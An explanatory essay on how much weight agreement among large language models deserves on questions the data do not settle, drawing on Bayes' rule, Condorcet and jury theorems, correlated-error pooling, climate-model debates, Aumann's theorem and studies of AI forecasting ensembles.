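# Shared priors and agreement among language models on questions the data do not settle

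## What agreement among models can mean when the data do not settle a question

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, and that its developer has then trained further to answer questions. Many such models exist, so anyone can put the same question to several of them and compare the replies. When there is plenty of evidence on the question, it is often sensible to treat matching replies as a sign that the answer is right. Agreement is harder to interpret when the available evidence fits more than one answer.

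The danger from AI itself is an example. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers agreed much less when 1,321 of them answered the same question, word for word, in a 2023 survey. Their median was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk averaged five runs of each model, whereas each researcher answered once. Averaging narrows the models' spread somewhat, but far too little to explain the fivefold difference between the two groups.

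Nobody has data that would single out 10% over, say, 3% or 30%. So the agreement needs an explanation, and there are roughly three on offer:

- The models hold separate pieces of evidence that point the same way.
- The models have all read one body of evidence.
- The models came to the question with the same expectation, or the way the user put it pushed them all in one direction.

The agreement would be impressive if the models had drawn on separate evidence, but such evidence is hard to find here. The models had no web access, so each could rely only on its training. Kauk raises the possibility that models are beginning to know something about their own abilities. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures: the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the bottom of the price range to 13.2% at the top. That would fit growing self-knowledge but, as Kauk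 says, does not show it. Newer models may instead be agreeing more closely because they share more training data.

Clearer evidence that the models learned from common sources comes from their explanations, 18% of which referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. But the models may not be repeating a single figure either, since 10% matches neither the median of the 2023 survey nor its mean of 16.2%. Kauk guesses that the answers reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training.

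People are bad at noticing when a consensus has only one source. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion based on a single primary source as in one based on several independent sources. This happened even right after they had said that independent sources were more believable.

A prior is the probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before counting the evidence in hand, and a shared prior is an expectation that several models have because their training data or training methods overlap. A shared prior can be reasonable, and may summarize a good deal of human experience. But once one model has given an answer based on it, another model's answer based on the same prior adds nothing. Similarly, a survey that appears in every model's training data is evidence, but it counts only once. In practice, common evidence and a common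 prior are hard to separate in language models, because the same training text supplies both the reports of evidence and the expectations.

A question's framing is anything in how it is put that could change the answer without adding evidence, such as wording, labels, an assigned role or a stated goal. An April 2025 forum post, *USA/China Reconciliation a Necessity Because of AI/Tech Acceleration*, shows how easily framing can enter a prompt. The poster asked six models how likely it was that reconciliation between the great powers is necessary to prevent a catastrophe involving AI and biotechnology, and how likely it was that such reconciliation is politically viable. Three of the six gave identical answers, 75% for necessity and 30% for viability, and the poster presented this consensus as the main point of the essay. However, the prompt began with a five-step argument that reconciliation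 is necessary, so every model had read the same case for one side before being asked for an "independent" assessment. Two of the three matching models also had search switched on, so they may have read the same sources as well.

Much smaller changes can also increase agreement among models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test with questions that have two defensible options, such as which of two names to give a cat. Some versions were worded neutrally, and others ended with a short tag that invited agreement. When the tag was a single tentative word, all 45 models agreed with the user more often than under the neutral wording, by 19.6 percentage points on average. A panel of those models would therefore have looked more unanimous.

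### How models come to share expectations

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. A training program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar and facts. They also encode opinion, including how writers talk about a topic, which claims usually follow which, and what figure tends to come up. Pretraining does not separate claims that writers have established from claims they merely repeat.

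The second stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reward the kinds of answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, prefer. The model learns much of its manner at this stage, including how readily it gives a specific number and how cautious it sounds on contested topics.

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, and developers get much of it from the same place. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study of forecasting errors, points to the public internet as a common source of narratives, framings and base rates (how often events of a given type happen). Spiro gives two other reasons why models might converge. Training on human feedback may teach them similar habits of judgment, and nearly all of them use the same basic design, the transformer. The study does not try to separate the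 effects of these three factors. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, infer that models with overlapping training text and similar training goals end up with the same priors and blind spots.

One finding makes it plausible that models agree because of the text they were trained on. *Low-Cost Assays* reports that models told in English to pick a word most often chose "serendipity". In Russian and Spanish the favourite was the word for sun, in Hebrew and Arabic the word for peace, and in Japanese and Polish the word for cat. The models settled on a default in each of 44 languages, and each default presumably comes from text in that language.

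Another finding fits less well with the idea that shared text causes the agreement. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out of the same documents. Pairs of models from different countries agreed very slightly more than pairs from the same country, at 0.095 against 0.090 on a measure that subtracts the agreement due to a sentence's position and length. If shared text were the cause, one might expect the reverse. The gap is tiny, and developers in different countries may well collect much the same web pages, so this is only weak evidence against the idea. It is still a reason to treat overlapping text as the likely mechanism and not as a proven one.

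At every step a model computes a probability for each possible next token, but these are probabilities of words, not of events. When asked how likely an event is, a model normally writes its estimate as text, often after some written reasoning, and it produces "10%" by the same process as any other phrase. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models rate their confidence in their own quiz answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. The preference for round numbers persisted even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. Dai and Wang suspect that the frequency of particular numerals in pretraining text contributes to it.

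This applies to forecasts only by analogy, because confidence in a quiz answer is not the probability of an event. Kauk's prompt also invited as many decimal places as the model needed. Still, the result suggests that two models can give the same figure partly because it is a popular one, and that an exact match between round numbers deserves less weight than it seems to.

### Questions the data leave open

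A question is underdetermined when the available data fit two or more incompatible answers about equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a shopper who has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Suppose that several models all answered "two oranges and six apples". The total alone cannot have led them to that answer, because it fits the other combination just as well. They must also have relied on something they already expected about shoppers or about puzzles.

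Philosophers call underdetermination transient when the evidence is insufficient at present, and permanent when no possible evidence would decide the question. The dispute over whether light was a stream of particles or a wave is a plausible example of the transient kind. Light should travel faster in water than in air under the particle theory, and slower under the wave theory. The physicist Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds and found that light was faster in air, as expected under the wave theory.

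The standard example of a question that data can never settle is whether Newton's universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed in some direction. Newton's laws yield exactly the same predictions in both cases, so no observation made from inside the universe could distinguish them.

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem raised a caveat that applies even to the light example. A failed prediction shows that at least one of a group of assumptions is wrong, but not which one, so a determined defender could have revised the particle theory to fit Foucault's result. Duhem also asked why light had to be either particles or waves. Philosophers have written about the worry that the right hypothesis is one nobody has thought of yet, and PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, traces this literature to Sklar in 1975 and its revival to Stanford in 2001. A hypothesis that nobody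 has written down is missing from every developer's training text, so several language models may agree on the best of the known options while all of them lack the true one.

Agreement among models is easier to judge if we sort questions by what could eventually show an answer to be right or wrong. Later events settle a forecast, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by June, so anyone can score it. This makes forecasts useful for measuring how far models err together. Kauk's question looks like a forecast but has no deadline, so another century of human survival would not show that 10% was wrong.

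Open scientific questions, such as whether life exists beyond Earth, have true answers that present data do not establish. On a page by the AI company Opper, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5, from three different developers, all vote yes on this question and give the size of the universe as the reason. Grok's answer includes the caveat that there is no direct evidence. The size of the universe is relevant, but three votes based on it still amount to one argument. That argument also requires some estimate of how often life arises on a suitable planet, which the data do not provide.

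Some prompts, such as "Pick a word", have no right answer. They are not underdetermined in the philosophers' sense, because there is no fact for data to settle. This makes them useful as a control, since if models agree on an answer, evidence cannot be the reason. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covered 105 models, found such agreement, with "serendipity" making up 46% of the replies to "Pick a word".

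### Why agreement looks like evidence

The habit of trusting agreement comes from a sound idea, the wisdom of crowds. When many people guess an unknown quantity, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is often better than any one guess. (Condorcet's theorem gives a similar result for majority votes.) Spiro stresses that the errors have to be roughly independent, so that they cancel. If everyone leans the same way, the average does too, however many people guess.

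With language models, the crowd is an ensemble, which pools answers from several models or repeated samples from one model. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that human crowds meet the independence condition because people draw on different experiences and sources of information, but that models with overlapping training do not meet it. Independence is most obviously doubtful for repeated samples from one model, since the same weights produce all of them. Using models from several companies helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

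A second intuition, about matching answers rather than averages, is that a question with one right answer has many possible wrong ones. If two people separately multiply two long numbers and get the same eight-digit result, it is very probably correct, because two careless slips would hardly ever produce the same wrong digits. This is a good argument, and it would apply to language models too if their wrong answers were scattered in the same way.

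Reasoners who are wrong often agree with each other. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer. Even when there are many possible answers, one mistake can be far more tempting than the rest. People asked for the capital of Pennsylvania tend to say Philadelphia instead of Harrisburg. They make the same mistake without conferring because they all associate the state with its famous city. Shared mistakes are more likely on a question with thin evidence than on one about state capitals, where at least some people know the answer. If the data fit two answers equally well, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) leaves each reasoner's preference between them unchanged.

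## How shared priors produce agreement: the probability theory

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds in place of probabilities. A probability of 70% means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 100 means the evidence strongly favors the hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 means it favors neither.

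Suppose a model starts at 70% and reads a study with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Its odds rise from 2.33 to 2.57, a probability of about 72%. If the study had leaned just as far the other way, the model would have ended at 68%. So it finishes close to 70% whatever the study found, and the closer the ratio is to 1, the closer the posterior is to the prior. Every other model that started at 70% finishes in the same place. They all agree, and they would have agreed just as well if the hypothesis were false. (Real language models do not carry out this calculation, but even a perfect reasoner in their position would behave this way.)

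Strong evidence can bring models into agreement even when their priors differ. If one model starts at 70% and another at 30%, a study with a likelihood ratio of 100 moves them to 99.6% and 97.7%. A study with a ratio of 1.1 moves them only to 72% and 32%, so when the evidence is this weak, models end up agreeing only if their priors were already close.

Suppose an observer with no view on the question asks ten models, and each reports 72%. If the observer treats every report as separate evidence favoring the claim by 2.57 to 1, the ten multiply to about 12,400 to 1. Most of that comes from counting the models' shared prior of 2.33 to 1 ten times, which alone gives about 4,800 to 1. The remaining factor of 2.6 would be legitimate if the models had read ten separate studies. If they all read the same one, it favors the claim by only 1.1 to 1 in total and takes the observer from 50% to about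 52%. An observer with good reason to adopt the models' prior as well could go as high as 72%.

### What a consensus is worth

A consensus is itself a piece of evidence, so it has a likelihood ratio of its own:

value of a consensus on H = P(consensus on H if H is true) ÷ P(consensus on H if H is false)

How strongly agreement on H supports H depends on how likely the models are to agree on it if it is true, divided by how likely they are to agree on it if it is false. Five capable models might have a 95% chance of agreeing on H if H is true. If they would also agree on H 90% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.06 and their agreement is almost no evidence for H. If they would do so only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19.

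The models that start at 70% are an extreme case. When asked whether H is more likely true than false, they will all answer yes after either version of the weak study. Both probabilities in the ratio are then 1, so the ratio is also 1, and adding a hundred more models with the same prior would not change it.

Agreement against the shared prior would be much more informative than agreement with it. A model that starts with a 70% probability of yes will answer no only if the evidence favours no by more than 7 to 3. So when models that lean towards yes all answer no, something must have shifted their estimates substantially, although it could be a loaded prompt or a shared misreading rather than good evidence.

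Asking for a probability helps in principle. An observer who knew that the models began at 70% could divide the odds implied by a reported 72% by the prior odds and recover the likelihood ratio of 1.1. In practice, nobody knows the prior that precisely. And given the preference for round numbers that Dai and Wang found, models might well report both 72% and 68% as 70%.

### Condorcet's theorem and common causes

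The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

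Models can make correlated errors even if they never see each other's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes inferring independence from a lack of communication as a tempting mistake. A secret ballot stops one voter from influencing another, but the voters may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same noisy room. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that something they all relied on was misleading, and therefore that the others are wrong too. For language models, the obvious common causes are the training text, the habits that later training instils, and the prompt. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four senses in which opinions can be independent, and argue that the right one depends on the causal network behind the opinions.

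One way to preserve the theorem is to hold fixed the influences that voters share. Among questions where these influences are the same, the remaining differences between voters may well be independent. But on some of those questions the shared influences will be misleading, and the typical voter is then wrong more often than right. The encyclopedia entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

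A made-up example shows how shared influences can reduce a majority's accuracy. Suppose they help on 75% of questions, where each model is right 70% of the time, and mislead on the other 25%, where each is right 30% of the time. Each model's average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority of eleven is right about 71% of the time, compared with 75% under full independence. Adding more models raises the majority's accuracy, but never above 75%, because a very large group is almost always right on the first set of questions and almost always wrong on the second.

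Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a general result of this kind. In Condorcet's model, each juror's vote is a separate signal of whether the defendant is guilty. In theirs, guilt or innocence affects a shared body of evidence, and that evidence affects the votes. An outsider who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not change what the outsider expects of the eleventh.

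Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority then approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a thousand jurors will be misled as easily as twelve, because voting averages out mistakes in reading the evidence but cannot correct the evidence itself. Earlier models in which votes depended on opinion leaders or schools of thought had usually implied only that a larger jury was needed to get near certainty. In Dietrich and List's model, no jury may be large enough to get near certainty, and even a unanimous verdict from an arbitrarily large jury may fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

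The problem is worse when the evidence does not settle the question. If the evidence fits guilt and innocence equally well, even the ideal observer has to rely on a prior. A large jury whose members share a prior would then converge on whatever that prior favours.

### How many independent models a group is worth

With numerical estimates, the loss from dependence has a simple formula. Error correlation, written ρ, is the degree to which models err on the same questions and in the same direction. Suppose that n models have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

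σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m fully independent models would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent models:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This equals n when there is no correlation and 1 when correlation is perfect. For any ρ in between, it rises towards 1/ρ as n grows but never reaches it.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Ceiling |
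|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, three models provide as much information as 1.5 independent models, and a hundred provide as much as about two. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a hundred models provide only as much information as about nine independent ones.

The formula treats every pair of models alike, and it applies to averages of estimates, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes. It can also miss a shared bias completely. Correlation measures how errors vary together around their means, so if every model overestimates every quantity by exactly 5, that constant shift does not affect the correlation. A panel could therefore appear independent by this measure and still overestimate by 5.

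Another way to see the role of disagreement is an exact identity from Krogh and Vedelsby, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out for forecasts:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the members' forecasts from their mean. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, and the event happens, so the outcome counts as 1. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their mean forecast is 75%, and each forecast is 0.15 away from it, so diversity is 0.0225. Subtracting diversity from the average error leaves 0.0625, which is the squared error of a 75% forecast.

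If both models had given 60%, diversity would have been zero and the average would have had the same error as each model. Whenever models give the same answer, averaging them is no better than picking one. Their agreement makes the diversity term in the identity zero but doesn't determine the error term, so the models may all be accurate or all be inaccurate.

Disagreement is useful only if it does not reduce accuracy too much. Replacing the 60% forecast with 30% raises diversity from 0.0225 to 0.09, but it also lowers the average forecast to 60% and raises its squared error to 0.16. The same arithmetic applies to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Aitchison and colleagues also cite a generalization that covers the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

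### Why pooling can make a shared error look certain

Extra models may add little, and they can do harm if whoever pools them assumes that they are independent. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) state this problem as their third theorem. They study priors that language models supply for statistical analysis. For each unknown quantity, a model gives a best guess and a margin of uncertainty.

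A common way to combine several such answers is the logarithmic pool. With bell-shaped distributions, it amounts to adding up the precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. If K models each give the same variance, the pooled variance is that variance divided by K. Zou and Liu's theorem has two parts:

- If each answer equals the truth plus an independent error of the stated size, and there is no other information, the pool is exactly what Bayes' rule requires.
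- If the errors also contain a bias that is the same for every model, the pooled estimate converges on the truth plus the bias, while the pooled variance still shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

In the second case, the probability that the pool's stated interval contains the truth falls towards zero. Zou and Liu call such a pool "confidently wrong".

To see how fast this happens, suppose the true value is 0, each model's answer has a standard deviation of 1, and the shared bias is also 1. One model's 95% interval contains the truth 83% of the time, which is poor but tolerable. With four models pooled, the figure drops to 48%, and with sixteen it is 2%. This happens because pooling narrows the interval while the estimate stays centred on 1.

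A more careful method of pooling answers can account for the similarity between answers from the same model. Zou and Liu consider a method in which each model has its own bias. However many times the models are sampled, the uncertainty never falls below what the spread between models justifies. But this does not account for a bias shared by every developer's models. Answers clustered around 7 look the same whether the truth is 7 and the models are unbiased, or the truth is 5 and they all overestimate by 2. No method can distinguish these cases from the answers alone; it needs other information, such as measurements or a record of how the models did on similar questions.

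The condition is plausible, since Zou and Liu measured error correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 among the priors they collected. The theorem is a classical result, as they acknowledge, and statisticians have studied the limits of dependent sources since at least the 1980s.

### Are there many ways to be wrong?

The multiplication example gave a different reason to trust agreement: people who make careless slips will rarely make the same one. This reasoning has a simple formula too. Let each of two models have accuracy a on a question with k options, let their errors be independent, and let wrong answers spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options. Then

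P(right, given that they agree) = a² ÷ (a² + (1 − a)² ÷ (k − 1))

With four options and accuracy 0.6, the two models are both right 36% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 5.3% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 87% of the time, compared with 60% for either model alone. With only two options, they agree on the wrong answer 16% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 69% of the time.

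A tempting wrong answer like Philadelphia lowers the four-option figure. If four-fifths of each model's errors are on one wrong option and the rest are split evenly between the other two, the figure falls from 87% to 77%. If all the errors are on that one option, the question effectively has two options and the figure is 69%, however many options are listed.

Those calculations still assume that the models make errors independently. If a shared habit makes both models choose the same wrong option on the same 40% of questions, they agree every time and are right 60% of the time, so the second model adds nothing. Agreement still rises from 41% in the independent, evenly spread case to 100%, so a panel can look more impressive because its members are less independent.

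Agreement can even count against an answer. Suppose that each model has a 30% chance of picking the right option, a 60% chance of picking a tempting wrong one, and a 5% chance of picking each of the other two. A single model is right 30% of the time, but two independent models that agree are right only 20% of the time, and three that agree are right 11% of the time. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse. *Epistemic democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem from majority votes to votes among many options, where the option with the most votes wins. Under that rule, adding voters can favor the right option even when each voter's accuracy is well below one half, provided that each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. Here the tempting option is more likely to be chosen than the right one, so adding voters makes the tempting option more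 likely to win.

Someone can find out which of these situations applies to a question about state capitals by looking up the answer. When a question is underdetermined, nobody knows a, or whether the popular answer is true or a common mistake, like naming Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. We therefore can't apply the 87% figure to such questions.

### When shared priors do no harm

One good reply is that priors stop mattering once there is enough data. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two reasoners who follow Bayes' rule, see the same stream of observations, and agree on which events have probability zero. Each must be certain that the two of them will eventually make nearly identical predictions about future observations.

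Even weak evidence can outweigh a difference in priors if there is enough of it. Fifty independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of about 117, which moves one model from 70% to 99.6% and another from 30% to 98%. Zou and Liu similarly found, on a small scale, that both the help and the harm from model-supplied priors largely faded when the number of observations rose from 20 to 100.

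However, priors wash out only if the findings favor one hypothesis over another. Findings with a likelihood ratio of 1 leave the odds unchanged however many there are, and fifty reports of the same finding should count only once. The theorem also covers only predictions, so people can continue to disagree about anything that doesn't affect them, such as whether Newton's universe is at rest. The washing out of priors is therefore a strong reply where evidence is plentiful, but a weak one for the questions at issue here.

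A shared prior may be a good one. If 70% of claims of a certain kind turn out to be true, every well-informed model should start at 70% for the next such claim. Their agreement is then a sign of competence, and an observer who lacks that background knowledge can learn a lot from asking one of them. In the 12,400-to-1 calculation, the observer made the mistake of counting the background knowledge ten times.

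But somebody has to have checked the 70%. People can do that continually for weather or football forecasts by comparing them with the results. There are no past cases to count for a question like the chance of human extinction from AI, so a prior isn't shown to be good by the fact that many models share it.

Agreement based on shared evidence is not necessarily a mistake either. In Dietrich and List's model, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence correctly. If each of eleven language models has an independent 80% chance of interpreting a complicated study correctly, a majority will do so about 99% of the time. Taking the majority view therefore reduces the risk of misreading the study, but not the risk that the study itself is flawed.

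### The precedent of climate models

Philosophers of science had much of this argument about computer simulations of the climate, years before language models. Research groups around the world run their own simulations, and scientists often take agreement among them as a reason for confidence. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton counted 118 articles since 1990 in six leading climate journals that relied on agreement in this way. The biologist Richard Levins expressed the same idea in 1966, when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that if several models simplify in different ways and still share a result, the result probably does not come from any one simplification.

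In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked whether the models' false assumptions were independent enough for agreement to justify confidence. She examined several arguments that it does, including a Bayesian argument, one based on Condorcet's theorem and one that treats the models as a sample from the plausible possibilities. Each argument needs conditions that scientists could not show were met. Climate models omit some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way, and nobody designed the collection to cover the range of plausible models. She concluded that these arguments did not show that an interesting prediction was likely to be true, or deserved much more confidence, when the models agreed on it.

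This point about agreement doesn't rule out other reasons to trust climate models. Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher, argued that confidence in them should come from the separate evidence for the physics they share and from their success in reproducing past climate. Likewise, separate evidence can justify an assumption that language models share, regardless of how many models make it.

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks that critics ask for too much independence among models. He calculates the joint likelihood ratio of several model results by multiplying their separate ratios together, then multiplying by a correction for the models' similarity. The correction is below 1 when the models' agreement would be less surprising if the hypothesis were false than if it were true. In one example, each of ten models is only 1.5 times as likely to support a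 hypothesis if it is true as if it is false, and the hypothesis being false explains their agreement five times as well as its being true. Multiplying the ten ratios gives about 58, and dividing by five leaves a joint ratio of about 12, which is enough to raise someone's confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to over 90%.

The example shows that related and individually weak sources can still add up to strong evidence. But the result depends heavily on the penalty being five. If the ten models always gave the same answer, their joint ratio would be that of a single model, 1.5, and the penalty would have to be about 38. Only measurement can show which of these two cases language models are closer to.

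Dethier defends the milder penalty in the climate case with evidence. Scientists have tested climate models extensively against observations, and if the models tended to agree on falsehoods, agreement should have accompanied error. The studies Dethier cites found that error accompanies disagreement. The same defence of language models would need the same sort of test, but underdetermined questions have no settled answers to test against.

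Dethier instead objects that agreement among models cannot favour one range over another when every estimate falls within both. For example, if all the climate models estimate that doubling carbon dioxide causes between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming, they also agree that it causes between 1 and 5°C. The way the estimates cluster might still favour one of these ranges.

### Aumann's theorem and its limits

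Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Such people cannot "agree to disagree", even if they started with different information.

Two people start at even odds on a claim, and each privately sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in its favor, so each announces 75%. If they know that their evidence was independent, each can infer the other's ratio, multiply the two, and move to 9 to 1, or 90%. If they know that they read the same report, they stay at 75%. An outsider who hears only the two opening announcements cannot tell whether the evidence was independent or shared.

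The theorem must be applied carefully even to people. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof uses assumptions that the usual summary leaves out. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people have and that both update it by Bayes' rule.

Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models at all, though they might seem to come closer to its conditions than people do because their training data overlap and they can read each other's answers in full. The theorem is about beliefs, meaning probabilities that someone assigns to states of the world and revises in light of evidence. According to Konigsberg, a language model has no beliefs in this sense, only probabilities for sequences of tokens. Two models given the same prompt also have no private information.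 They may process the prompt differently, but neither has seen evidence about the case that the other lacks. Konigsberg concludes that when three models agree, the apparent confirmation comes from their shared construction.

Konigsberg also denies that overlapping data gives models a common prior, since two models with different weights have different output distributions. This objection holds for Aumann's theorem, which requires identical priors. The arguments about shared priors require only that the models lean the same way on the question.

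The objection works against using Aumann's theorem to justify trust in a panel of models, but it is less convincing as an argument that their answers are no evidence about the world. In reply to the suggestion that models have something like beliefs, Konigsberg observes that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. Yet a thermometer reading is good evidence of the temperature, and two thermometers from different factories are better evidence than one. If both came from a batch that reads three degrees high, the second would add little. The consensus ratio applies to thermometers and language models alike, because it depends only on how probable the matching answers are if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

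The claim about private information is also too sweeping. One model's training text may include a survey that another's lacks, and models that search the web separately may find different documents. Their matching answers can then rest on different pieces of evidence.

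## What forecasting ensembles gain from pooling several models

Forecasting provides the most clearly scored evidence on how much weight agreement among models deserves. If several models put the chance of a government shutdown at 80%, researchers can see within weeks whether one occurred. Over a hundred such questions, they can compare the group's forecasts with those of its members and measure how much each extra model added to accuracy.

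The best-known early test is *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, which Schoenegger and colleagues published in 2024. They put 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament to 12 language models and took the median answer to each. The medians were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people, though with 31 questions only a large difference would have shown up. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the study also did not examine whether a better method of pooling could beat the best single model, or why pooling might help.

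A forecasting test is fair only if the models have no access to the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways they can get it: the outcome may be in a model's training data, or the material the model receives may include later information. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives an example of the second. Suppose a researcher asks in hindsight whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024, and allows the model to read only what was available in July. A search for "Google stock price analysis" may still return an article that states the answer, because search engines are bad at working out when someone wrote or updated a page. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and the effect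 on their scores was small even under pessimistic assumptions.

Live tests avoid both problems, because the models answer before the event. Schoenegger's was live, which is why Douven does not count contamination against it. (A review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, passes on a complaint about leakage in that study, which is hard to square with Douven's account.)

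### Where AI forecasters stand now

The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on ForecastBench, a running set of questions about future events. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, is an ensemble in which several models forecast and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final figure.

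There are reasonable objections to this comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human figures come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where forecasters receive the current market price. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 2026, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price. This matters for pooling too, because models that all start from the same price have a reason to agree before doing any work of their own.

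Results from Metaculus agree with those from ForecastBench. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of Metaculus' professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which cover early 2026, the lead was 1.25 points and no longer statistically significant. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, but AI systems now match or nearly match the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months.

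None of this shows how much pooling contributes, because the leading systems also search the news, use other tools and adjust their final probabilities. To measure the effect of pooling, we need studies that compare a pool with the individual models in it.

### Pooling models that cannot look anything up

Douven collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models had no web search. Ninety-four of the questions resolved after every model's training cutoff, so no model could have learned their outcomes in training.

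On these clean questions, the simple mean of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The mean was also no better than chance at giving true statements higher probabilities than false ones. This suggests that the mean forecast held no useful information about what would happen, though the test had only 94 questions.

Douven then tried two learned methods, which use past results to decide how much weight each model should get. One was logistic regression, which takes a weighted combination of the forecasts, and the other was a small neural network. Both learned from 160 older questions before Douven tested them on the clean ones:

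| Method | Brier score | Chance of ranking a true statement above a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 0.313 | 50% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 66% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 63% |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 50% |

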